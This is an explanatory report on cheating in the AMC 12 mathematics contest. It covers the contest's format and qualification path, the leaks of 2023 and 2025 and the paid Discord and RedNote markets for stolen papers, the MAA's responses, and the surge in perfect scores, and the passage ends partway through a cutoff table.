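# Cheating and AI in the AMC 12 Mathematics Contest

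## What is the AMC 12, and why do its scores matter?

The AMC 12 is a 75-minute, 25-question multiple-choice mathematics contest for students in grade 12 and below. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) writes the contest and runs it each November. It is the first exam on the path to the United States team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading world competition for school students. Teenagers also list their scores on university applications, and at least one other contest uses the scores to decide whom to admit. *Losing Meaning*, a 2026 investigation by Tatler, the student newspaper of Lakeside School in Seattle, reported that sellers offered the fall 2025 questions and answers online. AI tools can now solve a stolen exam at once.

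The contest began in 1950, when the MAA's New York section gave a test to about 6,000 students in roughly 200 schools, according to *Score Checking for AMC 8 is Now Available*, a page on a Thai website for the contest. The page puts participation today at over 300,000 students in more than 6,000 schools. MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions* gives the same number of students, across 50 states and more than 30 countries. That total combines the AMC 8 for middle schools, the AMC 10 for grade 10 and below, and the AMC 12, so fewer students take the AMC 12 alone.

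The AMC 12 covers the whole high school curriculum short of calculus, including trigonometry, advanced algebra and advanced geometry, which the AMC 10 leaves out. Each exam has an A and a B version, given about a week apart (November 5 and November 13 in 2025). A student may take both versions but may not take the AMC 10 and the AMC 12 on the same day.

### Format and scoring

Each of the 25 questions earns 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer, so a perfect score is 150.

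Each question has five choices, according to Pedersen's *AIME-ing Higher*, a 2026 article in the student newspaper of Stuyvesant High School in New York. A correct answer is worth 6 points, so a blind guess gains 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 points on average, less than the 1.5 given for a blank. Over a whole paper, blind guessing would average 30 points, while a blank sheet would score 37.5. Guessing breaks even once the student can rule out one choice (6 × 1/4 = 1.5) and beats a blank once they can rule out two (6 × 1/3 = 2). Guessing was even less favorable from 2002 to 2006, when a blank was worth 2.5 points, according to the AoPS Wiki, the reference site of the training company Art of Problem Solving.

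A student can score a fair number of points on the AMC 12 with few right answers, because blanks also earn points. Pengi's *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds*, from a tutoring company, gives averages of about 64 and 66 for the two 2025 versions of the AMC 12. Six right answers and nineteen blanks make 64.5. Fourteen right answers and eleven blanks make 100.5, which was exactly the score a student needed on the 2025 AMC 12B to reach the next exam. Each blank turned into a right answer adds 4.5 points, so an average student can qualify by seeing beforehand eight questions, about a third of the paper, that they would otherwise have left blank.

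Speed also matters, because the exam allows only three minutes a question. David Roytman-Kidron, an assistant captain of Stuyvesant's math team, told Pedersen that a perfect score depends more on answering every question quickly than on skill at complex mathematics. A student who already knows some answers also gains time for the other questions.

### From the AMC to the national team

The MAA invites at least the top 5% of scorers on the AMC 12 and at least the top 2.5% on the AMC 10 to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

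Those percentages are minimums, and the MAA has gone well beyond the first. It awards Distinction to roughly the top 5% on each exam and the Honor Roll of Distinction to roughly the top 1%. *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10 12 Awards*, published by the mathematics training institute Areteem, lists the 2025 cutoff for Distinction as 127.5 on both versions of the AMC 12. The lowest scores that earned an AIME invitation were far below that, at 96 on the 12A and 100.5 on the 12B. Far more than 5% of students therefore qualified, even in a year when students and coaches complained that cheating had inflated the cutoffs.

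About 5,000 students a year receive an invitation to the AIME, according to *The AMC* (Bajnok, 2024), an essay Bajnok wrote while director of the contests. Newer figures suggest a similar number. The MAA announced that it would invite approximately 600 students to the 2026 national olympiads, and its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) described those selected as about the top 11% of AIME participants, which implies about 5,500 participants.

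The national olympiads are the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and, for younger students, the USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad (USAJMO). In each, students write proofs for six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. About 60 of the best students then attend the Mathematical Olympiad Program (MOP), a summer training programme, where they start a series of selection tests for the six-person IMO team.

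| Stage | What students do | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 8, 10 and 12 | 25 multiple-choice questions | 300,000 |
| AIME | 15 questions with whole-number answers, 3 hours | 5,000 to 5,500 |
| USAMO and USAJMO | 6 proofs, 9 hours over two days | 500 to 600 |
| MOP | Summer training and the first selection tests | 60 |
| IMO team | Represent the United States | 6 |

AMC scores have mattered for more than qualifying for the AIME. Before the qualification rules changed in 2026, the MAA chose olympiad entrants by an index, a weighted sum of their AMC and AIME scores. In its older form, the index was the AMC score plus ten times the AIME score. Each exam could contribute up to 150 points, so the multiple-choice AMC carried as much weight as the much harder AIME. One more right answer on the AIME added 10 index points, roughly what a student would gain by correctly answering about two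 AMC questions instead of leaving them blank.

A few students reach the AIME or the olympiads by other routes. Students can qualify for the AIME through the USA Mathematical Talent Search, run by Art of Problem Solving, which can also nominate a small number of students for the olympiads. The MAA also invites the top-scoring girls to the USAMO and USAJMO each year. Full-time students in the United States or Canada are eligible for the olympiads, but only US citizens and permanent residents can join MOP or the IMO team.

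### How the exam reaches students

Students cannot register with the MAA themselves. A school, university, learning centre or math circle (a club for mathematics outside class) signs up as a site. One adult there, the competition manager, enrols the students, receives the paper and supervises the exam. The MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025) requires the manager to be affiliated with the host organisation and unrelated to any participant. Parents of contestants may not register a site, and home schools may not host. A learning centre must supply a tax form, a copy of its commercial lease, a business licence and a letter from its director or owner vouching for the manager.

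Hosting the contest is cheap. The MAA charges $3 a student, in bundles of ten, plus a site fee that rose from $55 to $115 as the 2025 deadlines passed, according to the MAA's *AMC Registration + Information*. New managers had to register by October 15 to give the MAA time to vet them.

The manager chooses the paper or digital format, and may split a class between the two. For the paper format, the manager logs in to the MAA's platform one day before the contest, opens the booklet and prints as many copies as the site needs. Large sites can ask for an extra day. Each student fills in a barcoded answer sheet, and the manager scans and uploads the sheets. For the digital format, students log in on a laptop or tablet, and the manager gives out a passcode when everyone is ready to begin. The software stops them after 75 minutes. The MAA recommends in its hosting guide that digital sites also print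 a few booklets in case of technical trouble. Managers at what may be thousands of sites can therefore have the complete paper a day or more before any student is supposed to see it.

The testing window, the hours when sites may give the exam, is also long. It runs from 8:00 a.m. to 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, almost 16 hours for a 75-minute exam. The MAA strongly encourages managers to test all their students together but allows separate sittings. A student in Boston who starts at 8:00 a.m. finishes at 9:15, when it is 6:15 a.m. in California, where a class might not begin the exam until the afternoon. To protect later sittings, the MAA forbids any discussion of the problems until 8:00 a.m. Eastern the next day. Later exams in the series have much tighter schedules. Sites give the AIME within a four-hour window, and in March 2026 all 29 official olympiad sites started at the same moment.

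Students may have writing utensils, erasers, blank scratch paper, rulers and compasses in the exam room. The MAA bans calculators, phones, smartwatches, protractors and graph paper, and managers must collect phones and similar devices before they hand out the exam. Managers must watch the room throughout and may not answer questions about the problems. Students may leave only for an urgent bathroom break, and they must leave their exam materials in the room. The MAA cancels the score of anyone who takes the exam under remote supervision.

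Students who take the digital version may have only one browser tab open. The contest runs in ordinary browsers. On Chromebooks, managers can use a kiosk mode, which locks the machine to a single program. On other machines, enforcement of the one-tab rule seems to depend on how closely the manager watches.

A manager who sees a student cheat must disqualify the student and tell the MAA. Indirect evidence and accusations go to the MAA's integrity address, with documentation. If the MAA finds that a student cheated on the AMC, it may exclude the student from the rest of that year's cycle, and after a second finding it may permanently bar the student from its competitions. Cheating on the AIME or an olympiad leads to exclusion from future cycles on the first offense.

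### Who uses the scores

Families hear most about the use of AMC scores in university admission. *Demonstrating STEM Preparedness*, from Caltech's admissions office, lists the AMC among competitions that can demonstrate preparedness. A Caltech application question in CollegeVine's *Essay Prompts* invites applicants to list honours in science and mathematics, with any scores, and gives the AIME as an example. *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026), an article in the Californian student newspaper El Estoque, says that MIT and other prestigious universities place significant weight on such contests, but it cites no admissions officer for this.

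Training companies make stronger claims. Tatler quotes the Ivy League Education Center, a tutoring firm, telling families aiming for Caltech or MIT that the AMC matters more than the SAT, the standard admission test. The Areteem Institute wrote in a 2023 open letter to the MAA that reaching the AIME can set one applicant apart from another. Both companies sell preparation for the contests, so their claims are weak evidence of how admissions offices decide, though better evidence of what parents hear. Parents who believe these claims have a reason to pay for a high score.

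There is less evidence that employers care about AMC 12 scores. Tatler found preparation companies marketing the contests as a stepping stone to careers in finance and research. Jane Street, a trading firm, is helping pay travel costs for students at the 2026 olympiads, but sponsoring the final rounds does not show that recruiters look at AMC 12 scores.

Math Prize for Girls, a contest held at MIT, uses AMC scores to select contestants. The entry rules in its *AMC Exams* required 2026 applicants to have an official result from the November 2025 AMC 10 or AMC 12. The organisers explain in *Frequently Asked Questions* that they have no other practical and uniform way to compare applicants, and that they consider the SAT less rigorous. They warn applicants that the cutoffs change each year and are generally higher than those for the AIME. Someone with a false AMC score can therefore take a place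 in a contest that the MAA does not run.

Researchers have relied on the scores for much the same reason. The economists Ellison and Swanson used AMC results to study the gap between boys and girls at high levels of achievement. They found the tests much better than standard ones at telling strong students apart, even at very high percentiles, but warned that contestants are self-selected and do not represent students in general. Calaway used the published honour rolls as a record of exceptional mathematics students across the country. Both uses depend on the top of the scale, where a few questions separate strong students from exceptional ones and where students who buy answers can add many false scores.

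The MAA told Tatler that it "does not recommend or endorse AMC scores as sole indicators" of mathematical talent, or as the sole basis for placement and selection. A university can still weigh an AMC score alongside grades and essays without going against this advice. In its *2025 AMC 10 AMC 12 Letter to Parents* (2025), the MAA tells families that the number of problems solved is not the measure of success. But it bases its own invitations to the AIME almost entirely on AMC scores. It also reserves the right to check any score that a student or parent reports to a third party against its own records, which makes sense only if it expects others to use the scores.

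## What was reported about the fall 2025 contest?

Many readers outside the math world first heard of the cheating in February 2026 from The Free Press, an American online news outlet. *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (Javeri, 2026) reported that alarm had spread through the country's elite math circles the previous fall. Javeri wrote that cheating on the AMC 12 had become so entrenched that it threatened the existence of the most prestigious American math contests.

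Javeri wrote that in earlier years a few stolen copies of the exam had passed from hand to hand the day before the contest. In 2025, before any student had taken the exams, sellers openly offered them on the Chinese platforms RedNote (a social network) and WeChat (a messaging app), and in the United States on Discord and even Reddit.

Javeri serves on the boards of non-profits concerned with education and public policy, and was an executive in startups and financial services. The free opening of the article gives no prices, sellers or documents. Tatler's *Solutions for Sale* quotes two further claims from it, that well over 300 students got perfect scores on the AMC 12A and that AI now lets thieves sell a stolen exam with answers. The fear for the contests' future is an opinion, but a reporter with access could check whether sellers had the real papers before the exam, and someone did check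 this in the case of Discord.

### The Tatler investigation

*Solutions for Sale* appeared later the same month in Tatler, the Lakeside School newspaper, as the first of two articles on the AMC market. It quotes Javeri, but Tatler's own work began nine months earlier, in May 2025, when a Lakeside student told the paper about a cheating ring of around 300 people on Discord. Discord is a chat service divided into communities called servers, which people usually join through an invitation link. The reporter joined several cheating servers and watched messages arrive.

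Tatler reviewed more than 300 messages and dozens of images, and interviewed three sellers who between them helped run at least ten servers with 30 to 600 members each. *SAT and AP Exam Answers Sold Nationwide*, a later Tatler article based on the same monitoring, explains that the paper saved full copies of the Discord pages as they appeared on screen, with exact timestamps, so that a seller could not destroy the record by deleting a message. Because the copies came from the newspaper and not from Discord, readers have to trust that the reporter made and read them carefully.

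The February article opens with a Bay Area student who receives the exam on his phone the night before and goes on to qualify for the USAMO. Tatler says the student is a composite built from many message logs and files, so the scene does not show that any particular buyer qualified.

The best evidence is one file that Tatler found in December 2025 in a private channel, which its owners had opened to the whole server after the contest. The file contained the actual problems and solutions of the AMC 12A, and the message carrying it was timestamped a full day before the exam. Tatler also read two exchanges in which sellers sent buyers files with AMC labels before the contest, and saw other files sent by private message or posted in channels with hundreds of anonymous members. These are much weaker evidence than the 12A file, because the market includes swindlers and a label proves little about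 what a file contains. Tatler reported no similar check of a file for the AMC 12B or for either AMC 10.

The timestamp fits the schedule in the MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 Teacher's Manual* (2025), which allowed most sites to open the 12A on November 4, the day before the contest and about when the file appeared on Discord. One dishonest person with a manager's access could have leaked it without breaking into the MAA's systems, and by Tatler's figures 1,840 schools took part in the 12A.

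Tatler also wrote that leaked tests and answer keys circulate on Discord weeks before the contest. This is harder to reconcile with that schedule, because managers do not have the booklets then. A leak that early would probably have to come from someone involved in preparing the exam, or conceivably from a Braille copy, since the MAA sends those by post. Tatler gave no evidence of either. It did document that sellers opened pre-orders in late September, kept them open through October, and often raised their prices as the contest approached. Many of these customers were presumably paying for a paper that the seller did not yet have, and Tatler may have conflated the orders with the leaks.

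### How sellers said they got the papers

Sellers told customers that they had bribed school or test officials, or had posed as officials themselves. Some said they had registered as exam sites, and one said the source was a parent's accredited high school, though Tatler could not confirm that the parents ran one. In its follow-up article, Tatler reported that another source was photographs people secretly took during the exam, which can help only students who start later in the testing window.

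The anonymous student campaigner told El Estoque that he had heard similar claims, which he called rumors, about students who control proctor accounts and students abroad who take the exam early and pass it to contestants in the United States.

Most of this comes from people with a reason to boast, because a seller who seems to have a reliable source can charge more. The MAA does check new sites. For instance, its policies require a math circle to be registered with the American Institute of Mathematics and appear on its website before hosting the contest. Tatler reported as fact that sellers got past the verification system. That would explain the file from November 4, but so would a bribed teacher at a genuine school, and the MAA's published replies to the newspaper do not establish which happened.

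About 50 students take the AMC each year at Lakeside, the newspaper's own school. Dean Ballard, who coaches the school's math team and has supervised the exams for decades, told Tatler that he had seen no evidence of cheating near Lakeside, "certainly at this scale". This is weak evidence against a wider problem, because a student who has memorized the answers at home brings nothing forbidden into the room, and even a careful supervisor would see only someone working quickly.

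### Prices and the size of the market

A full set of solutions to one AMC exam cost between $200 and $400 in November 2025. Tatler took that range from 16 advertisements and deals. The deals took place in private channels modeled on customer support tickets, and sellers later opened those channels to everyone on the server. The sample is small, but it includes actual transactions as well as asking prices.

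Each advertisement listed a contest, a delivery time and a price. Some sellers offered only an answer key. Others promised full written solutions by former olympiad contestants. The sellers paid these contestants, many of them university students, to work through the paper, often with the help of AI. Prices for the later rounds were much higher, ranging from $500 to tens of thousands of dollars in messages in four servers.

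A seller needed very few customers to make money. At the MAA's 2025 prices, a new site paid at most $105 for the smallest possible AMC 12 order, so anyone who obtained the paper that way recovered the cost with the first sale. A bribe would cost more, but the seller could spread that cost over every copy sold.

Some sellers had no exam paper to sell. Tatler reviewed three cases in which buyers paid hundreds of dollars for solutions they never received. Sellers also fought among themselves, and some published rivals' personal information.

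In the follow-up article, Tatler tried to measure the whole market. It counted 3,233 unique members across 27 cheating servers and estimated that the trade was worth at least $300,000. The newspaper reached that estimate by counting the reviews in which customers posted photographs of their scores and multiplying them by the price of the product reviewed.

That method could give a figure that is much too high. Swindlers have an incentive to invent satisfied customers, and a photograph of a good score does not prove that its owner bought anything. Some real buyers may also have paid less than the advertised price. But the figure could also be too low, since many buyers of stolen exams would rather not post a review, and a count of Discord servers would miss sales on RedNote or WeChat. Because the method could err in either direction, the $300,000 that Tatler presented as a minimum is better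 read as a rough guess.

The estimate also covers more than the AMC. Tatler described sales of answers to several national exams on at least 30 servers and did not say how much of the money came from the AMC 10 and 12.

As a rough guide to scale, $300,000 would pay for 750 to 1,500 exams at $200 to $400 each. According to Tatler's February article, 31,608 students took the AMC 10A in 2025 and 20,438 took the AMC 12A, a total of 52,046. If all the money had been spent on those two exams, and every sale had been to a different student, buyers would have made up 1.4% to 2.9% of test takers.

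The true share could be well below that, because some of the money was spent on other exams, and a few olympiad sales at five-figure prices would make up much of the total. It could also be higher, because buyers can pass the file to friends, and some files reached channels with hundreds of members. Even a small share would matter among the top scores. One percent of the 12A field is only about 204 students, so a couple of hundred buyers with near-perfect scores could fill most of the places on the Honor Roll of Distinction.

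The 3,233 server members are not a count of cheats either, because some were sellers, at least one was a reporter, and others may have joined out of curiosity or to cheat on a different exam. By the spring of 2026, sellers also believed that investigators had joined. In messages that Tatler recorded, two sellers warned customers that the College Board, which runs the SAT, had people inside the servers.

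The two AMC articles give different numbers of sellers. In February, Tatler reported that 60 or more high school and college students regularly sold problems and solutions. In the follow-up, it wrote that the same investigation had exposed "nearly two dozen" cheaters who leaked the solutions. The lower number may cover only those who obtained the papers, and the higher one everyone who resold them, but the newspaper did not explain the difference. The follow-up is not an independent check on the February article's account of the sellers, because it draws on the same 300 or so messages and the same three interviews. The evidence for a market with dozens of participants seems strong, but not strong enough to support a more exact number.

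### Evidence from other places

Tatler watched Discord, so Javeri's claims about Chinese platforms need other evidence, and there is less of it. In *Math Contests in Decline?*, the blogger michael-hldr (2026) wrote that teachers sell AMC questions and answers, often on RedNote, and recalled getting a friend request on Discord from one such account. The friend request is first-hand but slight evidence, and the post gives no example of a RedNote listing.

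A Singapore newspaper report, *Answers to 2026 top-tier US maths test popular among Singapore students leaked* (Diviyadhaarshini, 2026), is more specific, though it concerns the AMC 8, the middle school exam. It relayed findings by the Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao that answers to the January 2026 exam were on sale on several Chinese e-commerce sites and at least one social media platform. One site charged 100 yuan (19 Singapore dollars), a small fraction of what Discord sellers had asked for the AMC 10 and 12 two months earlier.

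It is unclear when those listings went up, but the report came out on January 26, and the MAA's calendar allowed American schools to give the AMC 8 until January 28, so the answers were on sale while some students could still use them. The answers may have come from someone who took the exam in the first days of that week, so the listings do not prove that anyone stole the paper in advance, but they make Javeri's description of open selling on Chinese sites more believable. None of these accounts names WeChat.

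Students and parents made similar complaints in the United States. In *Stop cheating in MAA competitions*, a petition from December 28, 2025, unnamed "community members" told the MAA's board that papers for the AMC 8, 10 and 12 often circulate days before the official date, and that sellers offer authentic tests on social media. The petition had only 34 signatures. An opinion writer in The Saratoga Falcon, a Californian high school's student newspaper, blamed the MAA's practice of sending out digital copies in advance so that they can be printed. Both complaints record what contestants believed, but they add little to the evidence that the papers leaked, because the petitioners did not reproduce the listings they meant and both complaints rely on the same unusual scores.

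### What the MAA confirmed

One seller assured customers on Discord that anyone who cheated well would not get caught. The MAA did catch some people, but took months to say so publicly. On December 23, 2025, it replied by email to questions from Ballard, calling the integrity of its contests "an ongoing priority". It said it had strengthened security for the 2025-26 cycle but would keep some measures secret so that they would remain effective. It neither confirmed nor denied a leak. Ballard shared the reply with Tatler, and other people who had written to the MAA posted the identical text online.

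In a statement for the follow-up article, Kristin Morris, the MAA's director of marketing and communications, told Tatler that the MAA had received reports of cheating, including some about Discord, and that its reviews had "identified confirmed violations". She said the MAA had disqualified competitors and banned some of them for life. She declined to say how many cases there were, who was involved or what criteria the MAA used to identify violations.

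This is the most authoritative confirmation of cheating in the 2025-26 cycle, because it comes from the organization that has the answer sheets and the most to lose by admitting a problem. But Morris did not say which exams the violations concerned, or whether the confirmed cases were the ones people had reported from Discord. Unless the MAA went beyond its published penalties, the people it banned for life were either repeat offenders or had cheated in a later round. Morris also did not say whether any of them was a seller, and Tatler found no sign that the MAA had referred a seller to the police.

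Morris cited competitors' privacy and the protection of security practices as reasons for withholding details. Privacy is a good reason not to publish names, and security is a good reason not to explain how the MAA detects cheating. Neither obviously rules out publishing the total number of competitors caught, which would identify nobody and would help honest students judge how far to trust the results. But if the total were low, sellers and their customers would learn how rarely the MAA catches anyone.

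## How did the exams leak before 2025?

Until about 2020, most reported cheating on the AMC was local. In most cases, supervisors or tutors had been careless with the paper or had deliberately helped students cheat. Often one dishonest supervisor gave answers to a small group of students or other teachers. Tatler based this account on a blog by Japheth Wood, a mathematics professor who supervises the contest, articles in three other school newspapers, and a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation.

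Dean Ballard, the Lakeside coach, told Tatler that exam papers once arrived weeks before the contest, early enough for teachers and students to read or even solve them. In the 2010s, he said, the MAA began releasing them only days or hours ahead. For the 2022-23 cycle, the MAA moved to an online platform from which managers could print the exam themselves, so it no longer had to ship packages, according to its *AMC Announcement for the 2022-23 Competition Cycle*. In the same cycle, it stopped letting managers supervise students remotely, which it had allowed during the pandemic.

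With the online platform, managers still received the problems about a week before the exam in the fall of 2023, according to a Tatler article about that year's leak. Giving managers an electronic file that early is arguably riskier than giving them a sealed package, because one person can send the file to thousands of others within minutes.

### The leak of November 2023

The A exams were scheduled for Wednesday, November 8, 2023, and the B exams for November 14. On Saturday, November 4, a user of the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) forums began posting questions there, on Discord and in direct messages. The user said the questions came from a "mock contest" (a practice paper) and asked for help and solutions. By Tatler's account, hundreds of people saw them. Within hours, a student took the questions to his competition manager, who confirmed that they were from the real exam. Contest servers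 banned the user, and AoPS removed the threads.

By then the questions were also on the Chinese platforms WeChat and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), where sellers reportedly charged up to hundreds of dollars for them. On the day of the exam, before many students had started, someone posted a video showing every problem and solution. Students could therefore cheat by getting the paper days early or by watching the video before a late sitting.

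The leaked paper was almost certainly real. *Stuyvesant Cancels Administration of the AMC 10A and AMC 12A*, an article in the student newspaper The Stuyvesant Spectator, reported that the leaked questions and answers exactly matched the exam that supervisors handed out on November 8. Javeri describes earlier leaks as a few copies passed from hand to hand. That description fits the older, local cheating much better than it fits 2023, when strangers could find the questions on public forums four days early and sellers were already using RedNote.

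How many students used the leak is less clear. El Estoque later wrote that thousands of students had circulated the exams, but gave no basis for the number. On November 4, parents and educators sent the MAA's board a petition, *Integrity Issue Concerning Leaked AMC 10/12A 2023 Exam* (2023), with screenshots of the online discussions attached. It eventually gathered more than 4,500 signatures, so an audience in the thousands is believable, though many of the signers presumably never took the exam. The petition may also have helped spread the leak. On November 6, a second petitioner complained in *Integrity of AMC 10/12A Exam* (2023) that the first petition contained many real questions from the 12A. People were sharing the first petition on AoPS and in several large Discord servers, and anyone who had been offered a stolen paper could use it to check that the file was genuine.

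### Why the MAA kept the paper

The first petitioners wanted the MAA to investigate at once, send revised exams to every site and protect the following week's B exams. Many students would have accepted a cancellation or a postponement. The MAA did neither, and it was slow to tell schools what to do.

Brian Sterr, faculty adviser to the Stuyvesant math team, told The Stuyvesant Spectator that he phoned the MAA on Tuesday, the day before the exam, to find out whether to print it. The person who answered did not know and promised that a supervisor would call back, but no one did. The MAA eventually left the decision to each school.

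Schools in the same city then made different choices. Stuyvesant canceled both A exams. Hunter had already copied the exams, so it planned to use them for practice. Sterr's colleagues at Bronx Science had the same plan until an assistant principal persuaded them to give the exam officially. Audrey Jing, a Stuyvesant sophomore, traveled to another test center to take the AMC 10A because she wanted a second chance in case one exam went badly, but students who could not travel lost that chance.

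Ballard was more sympathetic to the MAA. He told Tatler that the MAA had very little time to put together another exam, and that rescheduling at the last minute could have had "a ton of unpleasant consequences." Ballard is a coach, not an MAA official, so this is an informed guess at its reasons, but a plausible one. The MAA had four days, including a weekend, to replace a paper that some sites had already printed. It presumably had the B exams ready, but using them on November 8 would have left nothing for November 14. The B exams were also the normal fallback, since the MAA's *AMC Policies* for that cycle required a school that closed on the day of the A exams to switch to them.

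After the exam, Areteem asked the MAA in its *Open Letter to the AMC Office at the MAA* (2023) to make that year's scores fair to all students. It suggested either a new, reliably supervised exam for all or some students or a change to the cutoffs or scoring. It also asked the MAA to publish the findings of its investigation and explain its decisions.

### What the MAA said about the source

The MAA acknowledged the leak in a notice in its *Competition Updates* (2024) and kept the notice on its website into the following year. It said that "elements" of the A exams had leaked and that it had identified the source, a single test site. It disqualified the site for that cycle and banned it from hosting in the future. It also promised to restructure how it distributed the contests in the United States and abroad.

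The notice did not name the site or its country, or explain how the paper got from there to the forums. The Wall Street Journal documented the leak of AMC materials in China, according to Tatler, but that does not establish where the first copy came from, because a file from an American site could have reached Chinese sellers within minutes.

Banning one site did nothing about the students who had already seen the paper, so the MAA relied on its testing platform, where staff and AI software looked for unusual patterns in the overall results and in individual scores. The Tatler reporter guessed that this meant comparing students with their own earlier results. Some students doubted that this would work because scores vary so much from year to year. A student taking the contest for the first time would also have no earlier AMC score to compare.

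On a results page, *Updated on Jan. 25th, 2024, AMC8 Results are out* (2024), the contest organizer at a Rutgers University site also reported "obvious anomalies" in the site's AMC 12A scores and was waiting for guidance from the MAA. In the meantime, students had to sign an honor statement before they could see their 12A scores. The organizer also considered grading their scratch paper and sending an opinion to the MAA. Scratch paper is worth checking because a student who has memorized an answer may have no working to show. The page gives no figures for the anomalies, but the organizer had seen the scores and posted the site's AMC 10A results without requiring an honor statement.

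For the B exams, the MAA did not give managers the paper until the day before they were held. Tatler reported no similar public posting of the questions that week, although sellers continued to advertise pre-orders. On November 10, another petition, *Expose Cheating on MAA's AMC 12B Examination* (2023), claimed that questions from the 12B were already on Discord and reproduced what it said were the first four. Managers were not due to receive the paper for another three days. The questions could have come from someone with earlier access, but they could equally have been invented, and the petition included no confirmation from a manager like the one that had settled the matter for the 12A.

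### One paper, thousands of sites

The next complaints came within about two months. In early 2024, students, parents and educators petitioned the MAA in *Immediate actions to uphold the integrity of AMC/AIME/USAMO Competitions*, which drew 1,279 signatures. They said they had found evidence of AMC 8 leaks on Discord, and pictures of test questions with price tags on social media. They also alleged, in less detail, leaks of the coming AIME. The AMC 8 ran from January 18 to 24 that year, so some of the pictures may have come from students who had already taken it.

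The petitioners blamed private test centers, which they thought the MAA had let in without enough scrutiny. Private centers may well be a greater risk than schools, especially if they sell preparation for the same contest, but the problem would remain without them. Every site receives the same paper, so a single dishonest manager can expose it. If each of the 1,840 schools that gave the AMC 12A in 2025 had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1,840, or about 84%. If the chance at each school were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak would still be about 17%. Nobody knows the real figure for a typical site, but the MAA would need extraordinarily reliable managers to make a leak unlikely. Ballard similarly told Tatler that the chance of a leak was "an unavoidable part of this exam."

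Early delivery gives a dishonest manager time to find buyers. Managers need some time to print, but the petitioners thought a few hours would be enough for the AIME and the olympiads. Some Lakeside students suggested putting the whole AMC online, which would remove the need to print. They also suggested that the MAA write more backup questions so it could replace a leaked exam.

The long testing window is a separate weakness. Even if every manager is honest, a student who starts late can get the questions from someone who has finished. According to Tatler, stories about cheating between time zones were considered an urban legend before 2023. The video posted on exam day showed that the method was practical.

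Foreign test sites make the window harder to control. The MAA licenses partners to run the contest abroad and requires them to give it at the same time as American sites. But the American window opens at 8:00 a.m. Eastern time, which in November is 9:00 p.m. in Beijing. A partner there would have to start late in the evening or wait until the next morning, by which time many American students would have finished. If the partner broke the rules and held the exam on the morning of the official date, its students would finish while it was still the previous evening in the United States. The MAA also keeps foreign results out of its system, so its checks for unusual scores may not cover students abroad.

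### The safeguards of 2024

In August 2024 the MAA discussed the leaks in *Team USA Takes First Place in the International Math Olympiad*, a press release celebrating that summer's American victory. The MAA called the year "trying" and acknowledged "evidence of leaks in the entry-level competitions." It said that it had changed some security measures during the cycle and would also recheck its thousands of sites, significantly shorten the time in which the contest was available to students, and bring in experienced leaders to support the staff who ran the program.

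Rechecking sites most directly addresses dishonest managers. In 2023-24, a tutoring center needed only a website and a valid tax form to register. MAA rules from a later cycle also require a lease, a business license and a letter from the director. These documents make it harder to register a fake tutoring center, but they would not stop a manager at a real one from selling the paper. The MAA did not adopt the petitioners' proposal to exclude private centers.

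The promise of shorter availability is harder to match to later changes. The MAA shortened the window for the national olympiads in 2024, according to El Estoque, but the later rules for the AMC 10 and 12 keep the same testing window as in 2023-24. The MAA did cut managers' early access, from about a week before the 2023 A exams to no more than two days in 2025. Its manual gave most sites one day, and sellers described an ordinary site's lead as only a few hours. Shorter access leaves less time for sellers and for honest people to notice a leak, though one evening is enough to memorize 25 answers. In 2023, honest people discovered the leak four days before the exam, which was already too late for the MAA to replace the paper.

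There is little evidence about cheating on the fall 2024 AMC 10 and 12, the first held after these announcements. Tatler says cheating became larger and more businesslike in 2024 and 2025, but the messages it collected date only from the spring of 2025. The Discord ring that prompted its investigation was already large that May, so part of the market existed before the fall 2025 contest. The student campaigner quoted by El Estoque learned of the cheating in late 2024 and wrote about it on AoPS, which drew interest from many other students. Neither newspaper reported that anyone had matched a leaked file to the real fall 2024 exam, as a manager had done in 2023 and Tatler did for the 2025 AMC 12A.

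## What do the scores show?

The 2025 AMC 12A produced far more perfect scores than any earlier version of the exam. Tatler, citing published MAA data, reported that more than 250 students scored a perfect 150. It wrote that the number rarely passed 30 in previous years and that the record was 46. In 2020, the A and B versions had 18 perfect scores combined. Perfect scores were once rare enough that the MAA's *59th Annual Summary of High School Results and Awards* (2008) included photographs of the students who earned them.

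Other reports give higher numbers for 2025. The Saratoga Falcon put the count at around 300, compared with a usual 50 or so, and Javeri's figure was well over 300. These numbers may be consistent with "more than 250", which sets no upper limit. The writers may also have looked at the data at different times, or some may have included perfect scores from the 12B. The Falcon's usual figure of 50 is higher than Tatler's record for any year, so it may also combine the 12A and 12B. The phrase "only a handful" in Javeri's subtitle understates the number of students who got perfect scores in the better years before AI.

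### Checking the count against the awards

The cutoff for the Honor Roll of Distinction, the award for the top 1%, provides a rough check on these reports. On the 12A, 1% of students was about 204, and the cutoff was 150, a perfect score. If the MAA wanted to honor at least 1% of students, about 204 or more must have had perfect scores.

The MAA may instead have wanted to honor no more than 1%, and then the number of perfect scores could be somewhat lower. The next possible score below 150 is 145.5, for 24 right answers and one blank, and the MAA may have stopped at 150 because including those students would have put it over 1%. But if there were only 46 perfect scores, going over 1% would have required more than 150 students with exactly one blank and no mistakes. The MAA's *2011 AMC 10 A and B Contest Score Distributions* shows 24 such students on the 10A and 5 on the 10B, in larger fields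 than the 2025 12A had. The award therefore makes a count near the old record very unlikely. It does not show whether the true number was 250 or 350, because the MAA could not have set the cutoff above 150.

The lines for both awards, as Areteem lists them, show how unusual 2025 was.

| Contest | 12A, top 1% | 12A, top 5% | 12B, top 1% | 12B, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 123 | 100.5 | 120 | 97.5 |
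| Spring 2021 | 133.5 | 114 | 132 | 109.5 |
| Fall 2021 | 130.5 | 111 | 130 | 103.5 |
| 2022 | 126 | 106.5 | 129 | 105 |
| 2023 | 136.5 | 112.5 | 139.5 | 115.5 |
| 2024 | 135 | 111 | 139.5 | 114 |
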